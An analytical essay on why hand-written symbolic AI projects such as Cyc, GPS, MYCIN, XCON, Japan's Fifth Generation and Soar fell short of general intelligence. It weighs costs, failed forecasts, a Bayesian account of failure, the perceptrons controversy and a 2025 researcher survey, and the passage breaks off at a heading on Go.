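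A general theorem prover can answer a question put to Cyc, but with millions of assertions to choose from it is usually too slow. Cyc therefore stores what people write separately from the forms it uses for fast reasoning, much as McCarthy and Hayes separated the epistemological part of intelligence from the heuristic part. A translator turns each CycL sentence into one or more of the faster forms, and each form has its own reasoning module.

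One kind of module handles categories that exclude each other. Suppose someone asks whether Manitoba is a person, and Cyc contains assertions that provinces are places and that nothing is both a place and a person. The module follows the links from Manitoba to "province" to "place", finds that "place" excludes "person", and answers no without trying any other rules. The modules post their intermediate results in a shared area of memory, where other modules can build on them.

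When a query took too long, the staff would ask an expert how to solve it quickly and write the shortcut into Cyc as a specialised representation. According to Liu, Cyc had two of these in 1986, 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. In 2010 the team turned off Cyc's most general theorem prover because Cyc ran faster without it. Cyc therefore misses some conclusions that follow from its assertions, a limitation Lenat had already accepted in 1995.

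Lenat and Feigenbaum could have counted all these modules as knowledge, so the number of modules does not refute the claim that no unknown method of control is needed. But the modules did add to the labour, because the builders had to write many of the ways to reason with common sense by hand, as well as the common sense itself.

### What forty years of entry produced

Almost every figure for Cyc's size comes from Lenat or Cycorp, the company he founded at the end of 1994 to continue the project. Liu gathered most of these figures from books, talks, company papers and press interviews.

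| Year | Assertions | Labour or cost to date | Origin of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 1 million | | A book by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | $60 million | Press reports |
| 2015 | 15 million | | A talk by Lenat |
| 2021 | Over 25 million | | A Cycorp paper |
| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu's compilation |

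The team was re-entering knowledge in the new version of CycL between 1989 and 1995, so the total did not grow. By 2022 the project had used ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted, without adjusting for inflation. A 1983 meeting at Stanford had produced a better guess: 1,000 to 3,000 person-years.

The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress. Lenat called it a red herring, using Cyc's thousand or so occupations as an example. His team could have entered about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Instead, they covered the same facts with one general rule, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors".

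Some assertions are also much harder to enter than others. The team once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including getting it from someone and testing it. At that rate, 30 million rules would take 20,000 person-years, ten times the labour the project used, so most of the 30 million must have been much easier to enter.

Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. This may mean that a larger knowledge base was making entry easier, as Lenat had hoped. But after 2015 Cycorp worked mainly for companies, and Liu points out that written business rules are easier to formalise than common sense. Many industries also achieve a sevenfold fall in costs over thirty years through practice.

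### The forecasts and what followed

Lenat often compared Cyc to a pump that needs some water poured in before it can draw up more. He and his colleagues repeatedly predicted when Cyc would have enough hand-entered knowledge to start acquiring more on its own.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | The team encodes 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993 | By 1990 it was encoding what articles leave unsaid, and rewriting CycL |
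| 1987 | Ten years of hand entry, then ten of reading, give Cyc human-level knowledge | In 2007 Cyc still depended on hand entry |
| 1989–1991 | Reading takes over in about 1995, at 10 million facts | In 1995 Cyc had 1 million |
| 1995 | Cyc learns by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 a program that turned English into CycL was right about half the time |
| 2001 | Cyc has 100 million assertions by 2007 and all human knowledge by 2011 | In 2015 it had 15 million |

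The 2001 forecast relied on volunteers. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc and hoped that internet users would add ten million assertions in 2002. It later published a game in which players judged whether statements were true. Liu found no figures for how much the game added. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

In 2015 Lenat said that the work of priming Cyc with knowledge was 95 per cent done, and in 2016 he spoke of its "doneness". Cycorp has since doubled the number of assertions in Cyc. Yet in a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat wrote that staff still checked every axiom by hand before it was added.

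Large engineering projects are often late, so one missed date would prove little. These forecasts are more damaging because they also predicted that learning would speed up as the knowledge base grew. After it had grown thirtyfold from its 1995 size, people were still doing or checking the work.

### Tests by outsiders

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Marcus both favour symbolic methods. In 2015 they wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. A year later Davis added that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, and suggested that Cycorp choose any task it liked and show that Cyc did it well.

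Project Halo, funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, came closest to a fair comparison. Its long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle" that could teach science. Cycorp, which received about $700,000, and two other teams each encoded some 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a university-level course for American school pupils. Their programs then had to answer questions the teams had not seen and justify the answers. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three programs performed about as well as the median human candidate.

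This result is a success for hand-written knowledge, but it is not evidence for the breadth hypothesis, because the other two teams did about as well without anything like Cyc's store of common sense. The builders could read the syllabus in advance, so specific knowledge was enough, as the knowledge principle would predict. A test of breadth would need questions from subjects nobody had prepared.

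The Winograd schema challenge would have been more suitable. In one of its examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and a program must work out who "they" are. Lenat used sentences like these for decades to show why language requires common sense. But according to Liu, Cycorp never published a score on this or any other standard public benchmark.

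Some evidence suggests that Cyc was hard to use. In 2010, Jordi Conesa and colleagues examined ResearchCyc, a version for academics, and found that choosing the right microtheory for a piece of knowledge could take a trained specialist several minutes. They also found the hierarchy of microtheories difficult to reconstruct. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) admits that he never managed to use Cyc, although he admired the project and has spent his career building systems that compute with formal knowledge.

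### What customers used it for

Cycorp stayed in business for decades, and Lenat said it had always been profitable and free of debt. In the years up to 2005, about half of its revenue came from the United States government. Lenat estimated then that perhaps half of the paid work also advanced the project's own goals.

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, one of two well-documented applications of Cyc, ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks. With light training, an intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, so entering them all would take about 2,000 hours at full speed. The user typed a question in English, Cyc suggested fragments of CycL that might match it, and the user picked the right ones. Cyc then answered with a chain of reasons. Its common sense could still fail. One press report describes Cyc proposing an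 attack on the Hoover Dam by 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives.

The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn doctors' questions about heart surgery into database searches. Lenat later said the work required 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of Cyc's knowledge base. Of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions, 95 per cent were already in the knowledge base. This is the best published evidence for the breadth hypothesis, because it suggests that knowledge entered for other purposes was useful in medicine.

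But 120,000 assertions is still a lot of work for one subject. At the project's average of 15,000 per person-year, it would take one person eight years. To judge whether new subjects were taking less work to add, one would need the same figures for a series of projects and a comparison with an ordinary expert system for the same questions, but Cycorp has published neither.

Some former employees doubted that Cyc relied much on common sense. In online comments that Liu quotes, one writes that programmers often coded answers by hand to meet deadlines, while Lenat believed that Cyc had derived them from general principles. The writers are anonymous and Liu calls their accounts unverified rumours, so they deserve little weight. However, Cycorp's own description of its business is consistent with their doubts. Its speaker at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers called it "the last surviving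 large expert system company".

### Lenat's defence and the problem of reading

Lenat never accepted that learning from data had made Cyc unnecessary. The slides for his 2018 talk, *Why AI is only Half the Answer*, present statistics and logic as the two sources of power in AI. His 2023 paper with Marcus extends this idea to language models, which produce fluent text that is sometimes false, and it is hard to find out why they produced it. Cyc can list every step of a long argument and the origin of each assertion in it. Lenat and Marcus concluded that a trustworthy general AI would need both a system like Cyc to check a language model's output and a language model to translate English into CycL.

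Cyc's claimed advantage, that a reader can inspect the proof behind an answer, is real wherever someone must audit answers, as a hospital might. A valid proof can still mislead if assertions are false or missing, but the reader can see which assertion to correct.

Liu finds a difficulty in the other half of the proposal. Lenat had argued for decades that a program needs a large store of common sense to understand English. For example, it must know that a box can fit in a pen for animals but not in a pen for writing. He had also argued that a neural network could not acquire common sense from scratch. Yet in 2023 he and Marcus judged that ChatGPT and Google Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding natural language. They hoped that such language models would do the translation into CycL that Cyc still needed before it could learn by reading.

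If translating English takes common sense, these models must have acquired a good deal of it without anyone entering it by hand. That undermines the main reason for starting with decades of hand entry. If the models only recognise patterns in language, without the understanding Lenat had in mind, then his examples about pens and pronouns do not show that a reader needs that understanding.

### Formalism, quantity or secrecy

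Wolfram thought Cyc had at least shown the importance of frameworks that go beyond logic. Liu similarly suspects that much of what a sentence conveys cannot be translated into a symbolic language. In the literature on Cyc, Liu found only four examples of English translated into CycL, all of them simple, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps."

This is far from proof that a generally intelligent program can't be written in CycL. CycL is at least as expressive as first-order logic, so the argument from universal computation applies to it, and its builders extended it when they found something they could not express. Cyc gives more reason to doubt that sentences people can write and check will be enough on their own, but four examples from a secretive company are a small sample even for that conclusion.

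Lenat's own estimates count against the idea that Cyc simply needed more assertions. In 1991 he expected the turning point, when Cyc would begin to read, at about 10 million facts, and in 2015 he thought Cyc had almost reached it at 15 million. Cyc's labour costs make it plausible that it had too few assertions, and nobody can rule out that it would have begun to read at a billion. But defenders who choose a higher number would need a new reason for it, since the old reasons led to numbers that Cyc has passed.

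The record better fits a design that Lenat's approach could not reach. His staff could always make Cyc a little more complete by adding another assertion. By his own account in 2023, Cyc lacked a good translator from English, and the best candidates came from people who had trained neural networks on text. Nearly forty years of hand entry had not produced one. A different symbolic project might have worked on language first, so this is stronger evidence against Lenat's approach than against hand-written logic in general.

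Secrecy makes all these judgements less certain. Outsiders could not test successive versions of Cyc on the same questions, so they cannot tell whether its abilities levelled off or kept improving slowly. Secrecy may also have slowed the work, because few people outside Cycorp could find errors or build on its work. It explains less convincingly why Cyc never learned to read, since the company had strong commercial reasons to show off a program that could. In 2025 the company was still advertising Cyc. Liu wrote to ask who was leading it, how large the knowledge base had become and whether anyone had run Cyc on public benchmarks, and received no reply.

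## Other symbolic projects and what their failure proves

Cyc was a single, secretive project, so it is weak evidence about symbolic AI as a whole. Other teams published more, used different formalisms, and often tried to correct their predecessors' mistakes.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, soon after the Logic Theorist. To give GPS a problem, a person describes the possible states, the operators that change one state into another, and the kinds of difference between states. The person also ranks the differences by importance and supplies a table showing which operators reduce which differences. GPS then uses means-ends analysis: it takes the most important difference first and looks up an operator that reduces it. If something prevents GPS from using that operator, it makes removing the obstacle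 a subgoal.

The ranking is a heuristic that people tuned by hand. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If there are three discs and the ranking puts the largest first, GPS has to get the middle disc onto the spare peg before it can move the largest, and before that it has to move the smallest out of the way. It finishes in seven moves, the fewest possible. If the ranking puts the smallest disc first, GPS moves that disc to its destination and then has to take it off again to make room for the others.

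GPS solved problems in logic and trigonometry, and Chauvet reports that its steps matched those of a human subject almost perfectly. Newell and Simon acknowledged that they had shown this for only a small fragment of behaviour. By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had extended GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including river-crossing puzzles, sentence parsing and integration in calculus.

GPS was more general than anything before it, but a person had to restate each subject in terms of operators and differences, which was often most of the work. It was also weaker than specialised programs. GPS solved a couple of easy integrals, while SAINT, a program James Slagle wrote at MIT for integration alone, had solved 84 of 86 problems in 1961. Newell moved on to production systems, programs made of if-then rules.

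### Lighthill's verdict and the replies

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent fluid dynamicist, to assess AI, partly because of quarrels in the University of Edinburgh's AI department. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

Lighthill divided artificial intelligence research into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot building, which was meant to connect the other two and included general problem-solving. According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, he found the attempt to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and thought that chess programs played no better than human amateurs. He also thought that general methods took too long, because of the combinatorial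 explosion, unless somebody supplied detailed heuristics for the particular problem. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the brain models would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the robot work.

The council published Lighthill's survey with replies from four scientists, in a collection known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research in its own right. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main value was in explaining human thought, a field he called "cognitive science". Donald Michie of Edinburgh defended machine intelligence, while Roger Needham of Cambridge was closer to Lighthill's view.

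McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors without citing any specific paper. He also objected that Lighthill had left out the study of problem-solving for its own sake, whether or not it helped engineers or explained brains. He added that researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion and had been writing heuristics against it for years.

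The 25 years covered by Lighthill's forecast ended in 1998. Researchers had not abandoned the middle category, and Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody had built a robot with common sense. Lighthill was right that general search without knowledge of the problem would not get far, and most of the builders already agreed.

### MYCIN and XCON

The builders of expert systems started from the need for problem-specific heuristics. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, gave advice on blood infections and meningitis. It had about 500 if-then rules. One was that if a bacterium stains purple in a standard test, is round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from possible diagnoses to the facts that would support them, and asked the doctor for any it lacked. If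 two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

The team tuned MYCIN by running it on cases. When a specialist disagreed with its advice, MYCIN listed the rules it had used, and the team corrected the faulty one. In a blind test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time. The figures for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

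Doctors never used MYCIN in routine practice, since a consultation required a long session at a terminal and hospitals had no good place for it. Its disuse is therefore no evidence against its rules. An example from McCarthy better shows their limits. If MYCIN were told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, and the patient would die of dehydration long before the treatment ended.

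MYCIN's developers also removed its medical rules and offered the rest, called EMYCIN, as a shell for other subjects. One team used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung tests with about 60 rules. The team reused the inference program unchanged but had to write every rule about lungs.

XCON, also called R1, is the best evidence of what happens to a successful rule base over time. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the critic Drew McDermott) wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked orders for VAX computers, added missing parts such as cables, and planned where everything went in the cabinets. It was a production system, written in the language OPS5, that repeatedly found all the rules whose conditions held, chose one and carried it out. Its rules were so specific that it almost never had to undo a step, so it hardly searched.

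Digital put XCON to work in 1980. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and Digital estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. It grew from about 750 rules at the start to about 3,300 in 1984, 6,200 in 1987 and around 10,000 by the end of the decade.

In 1987 XCON's engineers expected to change half of its 6,200 rules every year, or about 12 every working day. Many of the changes were hard to make safely because OPS5, the language XCON was written in, gives priority to more specific rules and more recent data, so a new rule can unintentionally pre-empt an old one. Digital eventually rewrote XCON in a stricter style that made the order of steps explicit.

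Upkeep on this scale limits how large a program can grow. Suppose a team can write or revise 3,000 rules a year, and half of all existing rules need revision every year. At 6,000 rules, revision takes up all the team's time and the program stops growing. With a team twice as large, it would stop at 12,000.

XCON's subject changed unusually fast because Digital kept bringing out new products. Common sense is more stable. For example, the rule that people can see each other's noses doesn't need revising. The work of maintaining XCON is therefore weaker evidence about a project like Cyc than about programs for business or medicine. But a generally intelligent program would have to handle business and medicine too, and the ceiling would apply if people had to keep all its rules up to date.

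Mitchell attributes the brittleness of expert systems to common sense that the experts relied on without noticing and so never wrote down. By the late 1980s, companies and governments were losing interest. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a project to develop a new kind of computer that could process natural language and reason from stored knowledge. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes it as a ten-year, $850 million programme. When it ended, press reports put the spending at about $400 million. The United States and Britain started their own programmes in response, and Olazaran counts MCC, the consortium where Lenat started Cyc, among the American responses.

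The formalism was logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical rules and running it means searching for a proof. Prolog, the best-known such language, tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, backtracks and tries another. The Japanese researchers wanted to spread the work over hundreds of processors, which backtracking makes difficult. They therefore designed a language, KL1, in which a program commits to the first rule whose entry test succeeds and can't go back. This suited KL1 to parallel machines, but programmers had to write the search themselves if a problem called for it.

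The hardware goal was 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. The largest machines, with 256 or 512 processors, passed 100 million. One ran a theorem prover that settled several open questions about quasigroups, tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. The researchers also built programs for legal reasoning and for comparing proteins.

The conversational machines never appeared. Mitchell writes that the project ran into brittleness and lack of generality, much as expert systems had. Ordinary computers also kept improving, so customers had little reason to buy machines designed for logic. The project ended in 1992, and a short follow-up project took over its results.

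The Fifth Generation project tested whether faster inference would make logic much more capable. In an unguided search with 10 choices at each step, a machine 1,000 times as fast reaches only three steps deeper in the same time, and a machine a billion times as fast reaches nine steps deeper. If better heuristics reduce the choices from 10 to 2, the thousandfold speed-up adds about ten steps. Speed therefore helps most when somebody has already found good heuristics.

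### Soar, NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

A few researchers kept general intelligence as their goal and tried to build a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same while the program's knowledge changes.

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell began Soar in the early 1980s. It is a production system in which people write the initial rules, which suggest and rank possible actions. If the rules don't settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse and makes resolving it a subgoal. For example, it may simulate two moves to see which works better. It then stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so it can choose immediately next time.

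Chunks sometimes made Soar slower, because testing whether a complicated chunk applied could take exponentially long. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom solved this in 1990 by restricting what the rules could express in exchange for speed, the trade-off that Levesque and Brachman had described. Soar's most impressive application was TacAir-Soar, which flew military aircraft in simulations, including some 700 missions in a 48-hour exercise in 1997. Its developers didn't use chunking. They wrote its more than 5,200 rules by hand from interviews with pilots, and a new field of expertise still required a new set of rules.

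Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the assumption that a program never has enough knowledge or time. NARS gives each statement a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. If nine of ten known birds fly, "birds fly" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If 90 of 100 fly, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.99. A penguin counts as evidence against the statement, so it doesn't create a contradiction that ruins the knowledge base.

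NARS divides its time among tasks by priority, and can give a provisional answer and improve it later. This avoids the combinatorial explosion by giving up any guarantee of finding an answer. The designers tune the formulas that control how priorities rise and fade. In a 2023 comparison on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a slippery frozen lake, one version of NARS did about as well as Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. The environments in these tasks are much smaller than those a general intelligence must cope with.

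OpenCog Hyperon is Ben Goertzel's redesign of OpenCog, an architecture he began in the 2000s. Hyperon stores knowledge and programs in one large graph, and programs written in its language, MeTTa, can inspect and rewrite parts of that graph, including themselves. The team plans to combine logical inference, evolved programs and neural networks, so Hyperon is only partly symbolic. The team released an early version in 2024, and most of its publications are about the language and the speed of the underlying software.

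Goertzel expects "cognitive synergy", in which each component helps the others when they get stuck. He has argued that a partial system may therefore show little of the complete system's ability, and that tests of partial progress can mislead. This resembles the five design choices that help only when combined. If he is right, neither his team nor outsiders can tell from test scores whether the project is approaching a general design, and the team has to rely on theory.

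All three projects were still active in the mid-2020s, with small communities, but none had produced general intelligence. Interest in their ideas has revived a little. *Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), mentions a trend of borrowing from classical cognitive architectures to give autonomous agents common sense. Laird contributed to the report's chapter on cognitive science.

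### Four explanations for the failures

Defenders and critics can agree on this history and still disagree about why the projects failed. The formalisms may have been wrong, the programs may have had too little knowledge, the computers may have been too slow, or governments may have cut funding too early.

Early funding cuts explain some of the history. Mitchell links the Lighthill report, and a similar one for the US Department of Defense, to sharp falls in funding in both countries. But the Fifth Generation project ran for its full ten years, and Cyc and Soar have each lasted about forty. Digital also kept funding XCON, which was saving the company millions. Anyone who blames funding therefore has to argue that these projects were too small, as well as that others were too short. The argument about size is hardest to rule out for NARS and Hyperon, which have never had a large staff.

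Lack of knowledge was a good explanation for GPS's failure, and MYCIN shows how much a few hundred rules can add within one subject. But Cyc's purpose was to supply far more knowledge, and this didn't lead to the takeoff Lenat expected.

Computers have become vastly faster since 1970. If slow hardware had been the only obstacle, old designs should have become much more general on new machines. Faster machines and better algorithms did transform symbolic programs for exactly specified problems. AAAI lists hardware and software verification among their uses and describes their reasoning as far beyond human ability. Symbolic programs made no similar progress on open-ended tasks, which suggests that a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle there.

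That leaves the formalism, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Builders have tried if-then rules, first-order logic, logic programming, graded evidence and self-rewriting graphs, but without holding everything else constant. A proper test would give one well-funded team the same knowledge in two formalisms, and nobody has run one at this scale. The failures show that none of these formalisms was enough as its builders used it. They don't rule out every formalism, because builders tried only a handful, and any of them may have chosen the right one but organised the knowledge badly.

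### How far failure should lower confidence

Probability theory gives a way to state how much the failures prove. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the record, that a method can produce general intelligence. Let q be the chance that it would still have failed by now even if it can work. A method that can't work has certainly failed. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that the method can work, given failure so far, is

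pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Start from even odds, so p = 0.5. If q is 0.8, the result is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent. The failures have hardly mattered, because a workable method would probably have failed too. If q is 0.2, the result is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 per cent. The answer also depends on where a person starts:

| Chance before | After failure, if q is 0.8 | After failure, if q is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
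| 90% | 88% | 64% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |

A convinced builder who begins at 90 per cent can therefore remain fairly confident after failures that leave a neutral observer at 17.

The explanations for failure determine q. Suppose that slow computers, lack of knowledge and lack of money each had a 40 per cent chance, independently, of stopping a workable method. The method escapes all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so q is about 0.78 and the chance that the method can work falls only to 44 per cent. Now suppose later projects had enough computing power and money, and still failed. Only lack of knowledge could have stopped a workable method, so q drops to 0.4 and the chance that the method can work falls to 29 per cent. If forty years of work on Cyc halve q to 0.2, that chance falls to 17 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a failure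 is stronger evidence against the method when the project had what its predecessors lacked.

Counting failed projects is a poor substitute for this. If five projects fail independently, each with a q of 0.8, the combined q is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and a 50 per cent chance falls to about 25 per cent. But if slow computers alone would have stopped all five, the later failures add no evidence, and the chance stays at the 44 per cent it reached after the first.

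The value of q also depends on how broadly someone defines the method. For "GPS with hand-ranked differences", q is low, because able people explored that design thoroughly. They explored only a tiny part of the possible programs, so q is much higher for "some hand-written symbolic program, in any formalism". The record is therefore strong evidence against particular designs and weaker evidence against the whole approach. People who defend only the broad claim avoid the stronger evidence, but they can no longer suggest that anyone knows which program to write.

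### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

The history of neural networks is the best reason to be careful with q. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do.

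In the simplest case, a perceptron has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. It outputs 1 when ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must be 1 when either input alone is 1, so a and b are both greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron incorrectly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit turns on if the first is on and the second is off.

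The proofs in *Perceptrons* covered machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert offered only what they called an intuitive judgement that the extension to several layers would be sterile. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that readers nevertheless took the book as proof against neural networks in general. Minsky later said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book put a stop to them. According to MIT Technology Review, the field still regarded neural networks as a dead end when Geoffrey Hinton was working on them in the 1980s. Networks with many layers now power nearly all the best-known AI systems.

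Olazaran found that researchers had begun to leave the field before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. A group at SRI in California dropped neural networks in 1966 when its money ran out, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had also left. Rosenblatt continued, with plans for a machine called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. But the Office of Naval Research, his main and perhaps only backer, made grants of $40,000 or $50,000, according to its former official Marvin Denicoff, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. His colleague David Block had replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970, arguing that the potential of perceptrons with several layers was still mostly unexplored.

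In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes the verdict against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, with its own funding and authority. This weakens Newell and Simon's argument from the absence of specific competitors. On Olazaran's account, competitors were absent partly because symbolic AI had won money and prestige, so their absence is poor evidence that no good competitor could exist.

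But he goes too far in treating the outcome as wholly social. He assumes from the start that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, so his study could hardly have found that it did. He also reports that nobody knew a good way to train networks with several layers, which was a real technical obstacle. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told him that a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) tells his own version of the story as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences live happily until a rich "Lord DARPA" arrives, and the artificial sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill the natural one.

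An observer in 1970 who thought that a workable neural method would already have produced good results would have set q far too low. The idea was good, but the lack of a training method and slow computers hid that for decades. A defender of symbolic AI can reasonably ask for the same patience.

But people remember neural networks because they came back, and forget most of the ideas that didn't. Denicoff had lost count of the researchers who told him they would have succeeded with another year and "just one more million dollars". To estimate how often ideas that seem to have failed later recover, one would need a list of all such ideas, including the forgotten ones.

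Neural networks improved on task after task as researchers gained better training methods, more data and faster computers. Hand-written programs also gained faster computers, along with large knowledge bases and long periods of funding, but they still needed people to write new rules for new subjects. A defender of hand-written programs who appeals to the parallel with neural networks should therefore name the missing ingredient and explain why nobody has supplied it yet. Lenat did this when he predicted that enough common sense would let Cyc learn by reading, so the failure of that prediction is informative.

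### What researchers say when asked

The survey in the AAAI's report had 475 respondents. The association ran it for a panel of 24 researchers who worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. About a fifth of respondents were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

The most quoted result is that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

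Survey respondents also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, a question closer to hand-written logic. AAAI reports that 61.8 per cent put it at half or more, including 24.8 per cent who put it at three-quarters or more. The other 38.2 per cent said a quarter or less.

This is a weaker endorsement of symbolic methods than it appears, because only slightly over 55 per cent of the respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79 per cent of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. About 160 people, a third of the whole sample, gave the answer that headlines attributed to most researchers. People who work on reasoning may know more about it but may also favour the methods they use.

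It is also unclear what "half symbolic" means. If a neural network writes a proof and a small program checks it, one could measure the symbolic share by lines of code, computing time or importance to the result, and each measure would give a different answer. The respondents also did not mean only formal logic. When the survey asked what makes a process count as reasoning, 23.7 per cent chose the use of a formal system and solver, and 37.4 per cent chose guaranteed correctness.

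Press accounts blurred the questions further. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the survey as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough. "Current approaches" is broader, since by 2025 it could include language models that use calculators, search engines and formal planners. Its meaning also changes with the field, so the 76 per cent were not judging later methods.

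None of these questions was about whether people could reach general intelligence by writing knowledge in logic and tuning heuristics. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and want a large symbolic component, but still expect it to come from learning or automated search. The survey fits that position well, since 76.9 per cent of those who answered the reasoning questions rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important.

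Even a clear answer from a representative sample would be weak evidence, because experts have a poor record on this subject. Mitchell quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Claude Shannon's forecast a year later that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge in 10 or 15 years. Researchers also share teachers, papers and funding agencies, so 475 opinions amount to far fewer than 475 independent judgements. A survey of AI researchers in 1975 would probably have found a large majority against neural networks, and much of that majority would have been relying on a book whose proofs did not cover the networks that later succeeded.

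## Hand-written rules compared with learning and search on the same tasks

A contest can be better evidence than a survey or a stalled project, because every entrant is scored the same way. In speech recognition, Go, chess and a set of visual puzzles, programs that relied on hand-written knowledge have competed with ones that relied more on search or learning.

### Harpy and Hearsay-II

Between 1971 and 1976, ARPA paid several American teams to build programs that understood connected speech. The agency wanted programs that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstood fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University produced two programs for the same task, answering spoken requests for documents about AI.

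Hearsay-II split its knowledge among about a dozen modules for syllables, words, grammar and so on. Each module posted its hypotheses in a shared memory called a "blackboard", much as Cyc's modules do, and hand-written heuristics determined which module ran next. Harpy's builders instead compiled the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and how neighbouring words run together into a single network of about 15,000 states, in which every path was a permitted sentence. As the sound came in, Harpy followed many paths at once and dropped those whose scores fell too far behind the best.

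In a 1977 review of the ARPA programme, Dennis Klatt of MIT reported that Harpy understood 95 per cent of 184 test sentences and Hearsay-II 91 per cent of 22. That is a difference of one sentence in 22, so the two may have been equally accurate. But Harpy needed roughly a third as much computation as Hearsay-II, and it was the only program to meet ARPA's targets. Two other teams' programs understood 44 and 24 per cent, on tasks that allowed many more possible words at each point.

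Harpy's success suggests that one simple search through hand-written knowledge works better than many specialised modules under hand-written control. It does not show that learning works better, because people had written most of the knowledge in Harpy's network. Harpy was no more general than its rival, since its network had no path for a sentence outside its grammar.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

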